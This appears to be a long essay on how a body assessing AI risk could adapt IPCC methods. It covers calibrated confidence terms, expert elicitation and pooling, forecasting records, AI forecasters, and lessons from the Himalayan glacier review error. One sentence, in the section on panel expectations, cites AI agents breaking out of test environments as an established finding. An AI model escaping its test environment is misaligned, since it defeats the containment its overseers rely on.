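1. An author writes the finding from sources she has read in full, before she sees any AI summary of them.
2. A second author reads the same sources and writes a separate version. The two discuss the differences and agree on a text, or record why they can't.
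3. Ordinary software looks up every reference in library databases and compares the title, authors and year. A person investigates any mismatch.
4. A language model compares each sentence with the passage it cites and lists any qualification that the sentence has dropped. It does not rewrite the sentence.
5. The author accepts or rejects each item on the list and gives a reason.
6. After any copy-editing or translation, the author repeats the comparison for the sentences that changed.

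The second step is expensive, but it protects the joint reasoning that Buck and colleagues value. A body could limit it to the findings that will appear in the summary. Because models tend to rate their own writing more highly, the model in the fourth step should come from a different developer than any model that polished the text. A body also needs to test how many dropped qualifications its chosen model misses.

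People could do the fourth step without AI. If checking a reference took ten minutes, the 60,000 references in the IPCC's last cycle would take 10,000 hours, or about 13 hours for each of its 782 authors. The actual time would be several times higher, because authors cite many papers more than once and revise the text through several drafts. A model can repeat the comparison after every draft. People would then examine only the sentences it flags and a sample of those it passes.

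The results of all six steps go into the provenance record. Suppose an author reads Epoch AI's test of six models and writes "AI models cannot do research". The record for the corrected finding might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | In November 2026, none of six recent AI models met a research group's standard for its own staff on tasks drawn from its work |
| Source | Epoch AI's article, with the relevant passage and an archived copy |
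| Known weakness | The group chose the tasks and set the standard itself |
| Writers | Two lead authors, each working from the full article |
| AI use | Name and version of the model, the instruction it received and its saved output |
| Problems flagged | The first version left out the number of models, the date and the source of the tasks |
| Decision | Both authors accepted the correction |
| Next check | When a stronger model appears |

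Saving the output matters because developers retire models. The IPCC's briefing raises the question of how a finding generated in 2026 could be reproduced in 2029. That may be impossible with a commercial model, but if the output is saved, later readers can still see it and judge whether the authors were right to accept it.

The body should publish most of the record but keep writers' names internal, where the review editors can see them. Otherwise, a company or government that disliked a finding could pressure the two people who wrote it. Authors may also fill in the records carelessly, particularly near a deadline. To discourage this, a review editor could pick a few findings at random from each chapter and ask their authors to explain, with only the sources in front of them, why the wording is no stronger or weaker than it is.

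## Stating confidence and probability

Authors can't judge whether a finding is too strong unless they agree on what its words mean. IPCC authors choose those words from fixed lists. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out these lists, and the IPCC's 2026 workshop briefing still cites it as the source of its confidence statements.

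### The IPCC's two scales

Confidence describes how well the evidence supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". From these ratings they choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula sets the level, although more evidence and agreement should raise it. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those ratings and give no confidence level.

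Likelihood is a probability, which authors can take from statistics, models or expert judgment.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

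The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". "About as likely as not" means the authors have estimated a probability near one half. They are not allowed to use it to mean they don't know.

Confidence and probability have separate scales because people can be very sure about the odds of an improbable event. The IPCC's 2007 report gave the example of rolling a die twice and getting two sixes. The chance is 1 in 36, so a person can have high confidence that this result is extremely unlikely.

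The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science used both scales for sea level. The IPCC judged that if emissions stayed very high, a rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 was "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. Scientists understand how water expands as it warms better than they understand how ice sheets break up, and the IPCC assigned the projection medium confidence. Under the guidance, a probability can appear without a confidence level only if confidence is high or very high, so the report had to include "medium confidence" beside the range. The IPCC added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

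Someone designing a flood barrier may need an assessment's low-confidence statements most. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve such statements for matters of major concern and ask authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the IPCC has become better over 25 years at including information that matters to policy but has weaker scientific support. In an assessment of AI risk, information about most of the worst outcomes would fit that description.

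### How readers and authors use the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how readers interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), they gave 223 volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. They repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). In both studies, people gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. In the international study, only about a quarter of the answers fell within the IPCC's range. When the researchers printed the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", the share rose to about 40%.

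An AI body should therefore always print numbers alongside its likelihood terms, although most readers in the experiment gave estimates outside the range even when they could see it. Numbers matter even more for catastrophes, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance, and a government would respond to those very differently. Mastrandrea and colleagues also note evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

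IPCC authors have also used these terms inconsistently, partly because the definitions changed. Guidance from 2000 tied confidence to probabilities, so that "medium confidence" meant 33% to 67%. In the 2007 report, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the physical science group mostly used likelihood, the impacts group mixed likelihood with confidence, and the group on cutting emissions reported only evidence and agreement. Since 2010, authors have been instructed not to treat confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" means something different in the 2014 report than in the 2007 report.

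The 2010 rules did not end the confusion. Scott Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, analysed three IPCC special reports and interviewed some of their authors. He found that confidence terms had become much more common but that the differences between the scales remained unclear. A body could measure its inconsistency by giving the same ten findings, with their sources, to several chapter teams and comparing their ratings.

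Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a judgment before the discussion starts. This takes very little effort and records how much the authors disagreed beforehand.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Expert elicitation turns that advice into a formal method. Bamber and colleagues (2019) used it in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* because the available models could not give reliable probabilities for the ice sheets. They asked 22 experts how much the ice in Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level under different amounts of warming. For each quantity, the experts gave a middle estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

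The experts also answered calibration questions from their own field, to which the researchers knew the answers. Each expert received two scores. The accuracy score depends on how often the true values fall where the expert said they would. With 20 calibration questions, about 18 true values should lie inside an expert's 90% ranges, so an expert who captures only ten is badly overconfident. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can capture every answer by making the ranges enormous. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gave experts with very poor accuracy a weight of zero. They then used the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

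For warming of 5°C, the pooled median estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Adding the expansion of seawater and the melting of glaciers raised the total at the same 5% level to more than 2 metres. The IPCC drew on this study for its low-confidence statement about a rise approaching 2 metres.

The method assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the question that matters. This is plausible for ice sheets because both sets of questions require knowledge of how ice behaves, though nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100. Calibration questions that test the right skill are much harder to write for AI risk.

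### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 30%. The arithmetic mean is 15.5%. Another common way to combine the estimates is to convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back into a probability.

- 1% becomes 1/99, or about 0.0101.
- 30% becomes 30/70, or about 0.4286.
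- The geometric mean is √(0.0101 × 0.4286), or about 0.066.
- As a probability, that is 0.066/1.066, or about 6%.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, because equal chances that the answer is 1% or 30% average to 15.5%. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence. It treats a doubling of the odds as equally important anywhere on the scale, but a single extreme answer can dominate it. If the sceptic had said 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 15%, while the geometric mean would have fallen to about 0.65%.

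The choice of formula can affect policy, though few ministers would notice it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. By that standard, the arithmetic mean of these two answers would trigger compulsory measures, but the geometric mean would not.

Real disagreements can be much wider than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, in which a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Giving the groups equal weight yields 10% with the arithmetic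 mean and 1.7% with the geometric method, neither of which represents either group's view.

An assessment should therefore publish the spread of estimates and the experts' reasons along with any pooled figure. For example, the expert who estimates 1% may expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting in time, while the expert who estimates 30% may expect no such warning. Ministers who know this can ask how their own country would respond to a smaller disaster, which they would have no reason to ask if they saw only a pooled figure of 6%.

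### What panels expect from AI

The largest regular survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median published alone doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is.

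The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its expert panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave one estimate for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and another for a world where, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. In MIT's study, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk under a much broader definition of catastrophe.

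| Survey | What counts as a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 0.08% | 2% |
| LEAP, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 1% | 10% |
| MIT | For example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks | Not asked |

A newspaper could cite a real survey to report that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%, or at more than 10%. Much of the gap comes from how the surveys define a catastrophe. LEAP's lower figure is for the death of 800 million people, while MIT's higher one is for damage of $100 billion, a far lower threshold. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the median expert saw a one-in-four chance that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $93 billion or more by 2031. LEAP also reports medians, while MIT reports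 means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards.

The IPCC's rules would not allow an assessment to state any of these figures as a likelihood without qualification. Evidence on extreme outcomes is limited and agreement is low, so authors would say so and report the range of estimates as opinion. Under the same guidance, they could state well-supported related findings as fact, such as the finding that AI agents have already broken out of test environments.

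### The record of AI forecasts

If humanity survives, people who gave catastrophe a 1% chance and people who gave it 30% can both say they were right. Researchers can score forecasts of AI progress much sooner, and forecasters have mostly underestimated that progress.

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Both groups underestimated progress on four tests of AI ability. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

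The tournament also tested the idea behind performance weighting. Participants with better short-run scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk (all correlations were close to zero), so weighting people by their scores would not have resolved the disagreement about catastrophic risk. Pooling did help on the short-run questions, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. However, there was no evidence that the median beat simply extending the current trend.

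Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94% by September.

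Todd is a writer who scored his own forecasts along with other people's, and he chose which ones to discuss. Many of the misses also share a cause, steady improvement in the same few models, which raised scores on several tests at once. Forecasters with recent information have sometimes done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

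Forecasts can also go out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. It asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new result put the current length at 3.1 hours, about double the level when the survey opened.

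None of this shows that people have underestimated the risk of catastrophe. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, even though they were wrong about the technology. But faster progress matters for the LEAP estimates because they depend on the scenario. If the rapid scenario has a 20% chance and the slow one 80%, the risk by 2100 is roughly 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 6%. This calculation leaves out the scenarios in between, but it shows how assessors could update their overall estimate when progress is faster than expected, without asking anyone to reconsider how dangerous each scenario is.

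### Language models as confidence raters

*ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) tested whether language models can assign the IPCC's confidence levels. The researchers collected 8,094 sentences from the latest IPCC reports and had models guess the confidence level the IPCC had given each one. The best result was 47% correct, and the models consistently rated low- and medium-confidence statements too highly.

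Those models are obsolete, but the test's weaknesses would also affect newer models. The models were given each sentence without the studies behind it, so they had to guess from the wording and general knowledge. A current model might score much better simply because its training data included the IPCC reports. A useful test would give the model the sources for an unpublished finding and compare its rating with those of two separate author teams. If the teams matched each other only 60% of the time, nobody could expect a model to match either team 90% of the time.

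*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often models' answers to factual questions were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. An assessment author who asks a model to justify a rating of "high confidence" may therefore find several fluent paragraphs more convincing than they should be.

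### AI and human forecasters

Forecasting gives a stricter test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

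In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still led AI systems on the ForecastBench test. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. By July 2026 the superforecasters had lost their lead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, with several systems statistically level with them, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

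Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although they normally work in teams and update their views. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

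Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench shows AI systems the current prediction-market price for some questions, and that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested whether forecasters improved on the price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than they would have by copying it, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the results are evidence about the difficulty of the test as well as the ability of the AI systems. In retrospective tests, a model searching the web may also find pages written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) concluded that neither such leaks nor statistical noise had yet been ruled out as explanations for the results behind claims of parity.

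Results from the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten, so adding more models to a pool does not necessarily improve its forecasts.

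AI systems are therefore about as good as top human forecasters on short-run questions with clear answers, but an assessment of AI risk mostly depends on other kinds of questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Nobody had yet shown whether they had caught up. Both human and AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

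### Which uses are defensible

A language model can reasonably check the use of calibrated terms. It can look for a "likely" with no stated basis, a summary that says "high confidence" where the chapter says "medium", or two chapters that rate the same evidence differently. A person can quickly verify any problem it flags. A model can also suggest a confidence level, if the authors have already written down their own and have to explain any change they make after seeing the model's. The level in the report has to be theirs, because they will have to defend it to governments and because no test has yet shown that models can judge mixed evidence on AI risk.

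An assessment should include AI forecasts on questions that will have a clear answer within a year or two, such as whether a model will pass a given cybersecurity test. The body should print them separately from the human forecasts, since several runs of one model are not independent experts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has a workable format, which puts forecasts and reasons from three AI companies beside human experts' median forecasts.

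An assessment body should not use an AI model's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, either on its own or pooled with experts' estimates. Nobody can score such an estimate for accuracy, the model was probably trained on the experts' published estimates, and its developer has an interest in the result. A model could still help by listing the assumptions behind each expert's estimate and identifying which ones explain the disagreement.

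Assessment bodies can build their own track record by attaching short-run forecasts to their long-run findings and publishing the scores in the next report. Those forecasts need careful wording. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

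## Reviewing the draft

Authors who have worked on a chapter for two years can easily stop noticing its errors, so consensus bodies send their drafts to outside reviewers. The best-documented failure of this safeguard was in the IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change. It gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, and perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The claim was wrong, and reviewers had given the authors good reasons to doubt it.

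### How the glacier error survived review

The claim appeared in a case study near the end of the chapter on Asia. The next sentence predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 square kilometres to 100,000 by 2035. The chapter cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation group. In a letter to *Science* in January 2010, the glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues traced the date to a 1999 magazine article. The areas seemed to come from a 1996 report that predicted this shrinkage by 2350, not 2035, and for glaciers worldwide outside the polar regions.

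The IPCC had published every review comment with the authors' reply, so outsiders could see what went wrong. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) sets out the exchange. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Reviewers of the second draft made these comments.

| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | "100,000? You just said it will disappear." | They had missed this one |
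| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Large glaciers in the Karakoram range, in the west, seemed to be growing; she named the papers | They could not get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC technical staff | The whole section had only one reference | They had added more |
| Government of India, on the summary | The conclusion was "very drastic" and needed a reference or should go | They had removed boxes from the summary and shortened the text |

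The authors did not fix the contradiction Saltz had spotted in the chapter. One of Fowler's papers reported that many glaciers in the central Karakoram had grown in the late 1990s, while mountain glaciers elsewhere were shrinking. India's objection led the authors to cut text from the summary, but nobody used it to correct the chapter.

The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully, and the review editors for not making them do so. It also found that the lead authors had not examined the WWF report closely enough. More reviewers would not have solved any of these problems. Saltz's and Fowler's comments were two of the 526 expert comments on the chapter's second draft, and the authors had read both.

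The IPCC then handled the correction badly. It issued its first official statement more than a month after the error became widely known, and did not say in it whether there had been an error. The IPCC's leaders explained that the main communications post was vacant and that the staff who had worked on the report had dispersed.

### The InterAcademy Council evaluation

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures. They did so partly in response to the release of hacked emails between climate scientists, which critics said showed attempts to misrepresent data. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations, signed a $950,000 contract for the work, and seven governments and the World Meteorological Organization contributed money.

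The council appointed 12 experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They met three times and held further meetings in Brazil, China and the United States. They sent a questionnaire to supporters and critics of the IPCC and posted it online for anyone to answer. More than 400 people gave their views. The committee did not examine climate science itself. It had only four months before governments needed its report.

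The committee concluded that the IPCC's process had been "successful overall" but needed fundamental changes. The IPCC's workload had grown enormously, but the way it managed itself had barely changed since 1988. Drafts of the 2007 reports had drawn more than 90,000 comments. Almost everyone the committee heard from wanted review editors to have more authority.

The committee proposed triaging the comments. Soon after each review, the review editors would summarize the most significant issues. The authors would answer those in detail, answer other substantive comments briefly, and not reply in writing to corrections of spelling or style. Under this system, a review editor who had listed the Karakoram papers as a significant issue would have expected a detailed answer rather than a promise to look at them later.

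The committee also criticised how the impacts report expressed uncertainty. The report had stated with high confidence that in some African countries harvests from rain-fed farming could fall "by up to 50% by 2020", although the evidence came from a few unpublished studies. The words "up to" also made the statement almost impossible to refute. The committee wanted authors to rate the evidence and agreement behind each main finding, give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes, and record how they reached each rating.

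At the time, the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. Critics had questioned Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies. The committee did not investigate this, but it recommended a strict policy covering everyone who prepared reports. It also recommended that an executive committee with three outside members make decisions between the Panel's annual meetings, that an elected executive director run the secretariat, and that the chair and co-chairs serve for only one assessment.

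These proposals came from interviews, questionnaires and the practice of other organisations, and nobody had tested whether they would reduce errors. Several resembled the procedures of the US National Academies. Four of the committee's seven staff worked for the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm. Their experience was useful, but different evaluators might have looked harder at other models.

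### What the IPCC adopted

The IPCC accepted most of the recommendations in October 2010 and announced in June 2012 that it had finished carrying them out (IPCC, 2012). The decisions that governments took in Abu Dhabi on procedures (IPCC, 2011) and governance (IPCC, 2011) give the details.

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Review editors should use their full authority | Issued guidance, trained the editors and asked the working groups to write further guidance |
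| Authors should concentrate on the most significant comments | Agreed in principle, but left this to the same further guidance |
| Authors should rate evidence and agreement, and limit the use of probabilities | Endorsed new guidance for all working groups |
| Everyone who prepares reports should follow a conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| An executive committee should include three outsiders | Created the committee without outsiders |
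| Governments should elect an executive director | Refused, and kept an appointed head of secretariat |
| Leaders should serve one term | Agreed, but let the Panel make exceptions |

The IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors and made it a formal rule to publish drafts, comments and replies. It told the working groups' co-chairs to make sure reviewers covered every part of a report, because experts had not reviewed some parts of the 2007 impacts volume well enough.

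The IPCC responded most weakly to the two recommendations that dealt most directly with the glacier error. Its leaders warned in a published reply (IPCC, 2010) that a written summary of issues would affect the timetable and add to the review editors' workload. That was a fair objection, but without a summary, authors would have to keep answering every comment, including minor ones about punctuation.

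The IPCC's leaders also doubted that outsiders belonged on the executive committee, arguing that a body of nearly 200 governments already had a wide range of views. But the committee oversees the correction of errors, and governments that disagree on climate policy can still share an interest in playing down an embarrassing mistake. Outside members would have been most useful in overseeing corrections.

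The InterAcademy Council had pointed out that the people in charge of writing a report also choose the review editors who check it, so the review is not truly independent. It suggested, without making a formal recommendation, that a separate group of experts or an international scientific body could oversee reviews. The 2011 rules left the choice of authors, review editors and expert reviewers with the same elected scientists.

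### What later evaluations found

Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, examined the comments on the 2007 and 2014 reports, mainly those on impacts. In a sample of four chapters from 2014, about 70% of the comments concerned the science, the references or the policy relevance of the text, and the rest dealt with style or minor corrections. Most of the comments were therefore useful, but reviewers commented more on the beginning of chapters than the end. On average, 35% of comments were about the first quarter of a chapter and only 18% about the last quarter.

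Specialised case studies late in a chapter were among the passages that drew few comments, and the glacier claim was in one such case study. By contrast, a page and a half on geoengineering in one 2014 chapter drew 53 comments, although geoengineering was not a major subject of the chapter. The early draft of the chapter on Central and South America received only 391 comments, almost half of them from the IPCC's own staff.

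Palutikof and colleagues found that at least 80% of reviewers in most of the groups they counted came from developed countries. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States supplied about half of the reviewers for the physical science and impacts reports. An AI assessment could easily have a similar problem, since reviewers who work in English at American and British institutions may know little about how people use AI systems elsewhere.

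The study judged the process "fit for purpose", but some of its authors had held senior IPCC posts. One of them, Christopher Field, co-chaired the group that produced the 2014 impacts report. The study also did not examine how IPCC authors had replied to review comments, the step that failed in 2007.

*Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by the historian Paul Edwards, describes that step from his experience as a lead author of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. His chapter team had three review editors, one exceptionally diligent and two less so. Each had a day job and faced a technical chapter of 100,000 words with thousands of comments. Edwards thought the review greatly improved the draft, but that some comments might not have received enough attention.

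Formatting the first draft, sending it out and collecting comments took about four months, and the authors kept revising in the meantime. The comments therefore referred to text that had already changed, and the authors had to check them against both the old draft and the new one. Senior scientists' comments may have carried more weight because the IPCC shows authors the reviewers' names. Yet some reviewers with no scientific affiliation found significant errors.

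### How the National Academies review a report

The National Academies withhold reviewers' names from a committee until publication, so a junior researcher can criticise a famous committee member with less fear of the consequences. A coordinator and a monitor from outside the committee oversee the review. The committee must respond to the comments but need not agree with them, and the academies release the report only when both judge the response adequate.

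According to the InterAcademy Council, the people overseeing a review give the committee a list of the most significant issues it raised. The committee must respond in writing to these and to any other substantive comment it decides not to follow. When the council described the system in 2010, a group of about 30 academy members ran it. The group had its own staff, separate from the departments that produced the reports. At the IPCC, by contrast, the lead authors have the final say on their chapter, and a review editor can only advise them.

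The academies' system works partly because it is small. The InterAcademy Council used a similar system for its own evaluation, with 12 reviewers and two monitors, and the monitors could realistically read every comment and reply. The main weakness of the academies' system is secrecy. If the academies had reviewed the Himalayan case study, nobody outside could have discovered that the authors had ignored Saltz and Fowler.

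An AI assessment could combine the better parts of both systems. Palutikof and colleagues suggest that the IPCC could hide reviewers' names from authors during the review and publish them afterwards. For an AI report, the overseer should know the names throughout, because a company's comment about its own product should be handled differently from the same comment by an academic. An organisation with no role in writing the report should appoint the overseer. The overseer should be able to hold back a single finding until the authors have dealt with a serious objection, but not to delay the whole report, because that power would give anyone who disliked the report a reason to put pressure on the overseer.

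### What AI could do with the comments

Review takes more work in each cycle. The IPCC's impacts report drew about 37,000 comments in 2007, 48,000 in 2014 and 62,000 in 2022. The physical science report of 2021 drew 78,000, or more than 330 for each of its 234 authors. If it took ten minutes to read a comment, check the text and write a reply, each author would need about 55 hours. A comment that cites three unfamiliar papers takes far longer.

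A language model could group comments that make the same point, so that the authors research the answer only once. It could also match comments on an older draft to passages in the current one, and retrieve the papers that reviewers cite. If the Asia chapter's authors had had such a tool in 2006, they would not have needed to tell Fowler that they couldn't find her references.

The most useful check would come after the authors reply to the review comments. Software can compare the two drafts and list every comment where the reply promised a change but the text stayed the same. A model could add replies that do not address the comment, such as "more references added" when the new references do not support the claim. The review editor would then investigate a short list of possible failures instead of reading several thousand replies.

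Models can also check the draft directly. A model should notice that glaciers cannot both disappear and cover 100,000 square kilometres in the same year, and it could follow the citation from the WWF report to the magazine article. Ordinary software can find thinly reviewed sections by counting the comments on each page. The editor could then invite a specialist to read those sections before the deadline.

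Using a model to sort comments by importance is riskier. Suppose a report draws 32,000 comments from experts and governments, and 1% of them, or 320, identify an error. A model that catches 90% of those finds 288 and misses 32. If the authors never read the comments the model ranks as unimportant, those 32 errors may remain in the published report, and any of them could be as serious as the IPCC's mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

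A person should therefore still read every comment, though not with equal care. Suppose the model marks 3,200 comments as important. People would need about 530 hours to read those at ten minutes each, and another 240 hours to read the remaining 28,800 at 30 seconds each. That is about 770 hours in total, compared with more than 5,300 if they spent ten minutes on every comment. However, quick reading is less reliable, and if it catches only half of the 32 errors that the model missed, 16 still get through.

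A random audit, like the one for rejected papers, would not find the rest. About a third of the time, a sample of 1,000 comments ranked as unimportant would contain none that identify a real error. It would be better to have a second model, from a different developer, rank the comments independently, and to give careful attention to any that either model marked.

The glacier comments also show which errors a model might overlook. Fowler's comment looks important because it names papers, but Saltz's seven-word comment could pass for a query about a typo, and Hanson's complaint about references looks like routine editing. People also struggle to sort comments. When Palutikof and colleagues tried to classify comments into ten types, the two people sorting them disagreed so often that the team had to merge the types into five. A body should test any sorting tool on old comments whose importance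 is now known, including the glacier comments.

### Experiments at AI conferences

Research conferences on AI have tried such tools on a larger scale than any assessment body, because they receive tens of thousands of papers and have too few reviewers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues describe the largest randomised study, which took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They built a system of several language models that read reviewers' drafts and pointed out vague criticisms, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Automated tests then blocked feedback that seemed unreliable.

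The researchers randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews to receive feedback and used the others for comparison. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. Of those who received feedback, 27% changed their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and evaluators who did not know which version was which found them more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with the papers' authors.

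This design suits an assessment body because the model helps people write better comments and leaves the judgment to them. The model could have prompted Saltz to explain the contradiction in full, which would have made his comment harder to overlook. But the study measured how clear and informative the reviews were, not how many errors the reviewers found, and most reviewers did not change their text.

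The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, by having an AI system write reviews. According to the organisers' 2026 account, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that went to full review. Each paper received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside the human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

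In a survey afterwards, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. But people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and authors can prefer a detailed review even if it is wrong. The organisers separately tested how well the system detected weaknesses, and it did much better than a model given a simple instruction. An assessment body would need to run similar tests with errors planted in its own drafts.

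A conference paper is also easier to review than an assessment chapter, because its reviewer mainly has to judge whether one study supports its conclusions, while a chapter's reviewer must know what the authors have left out. AI reviews could still be valuable for the later sections of chapters, which human reviewers tend to neglect. The body should clearly label comments that come from an AI and never count the AI towards the minimum number of reviewers for a section.

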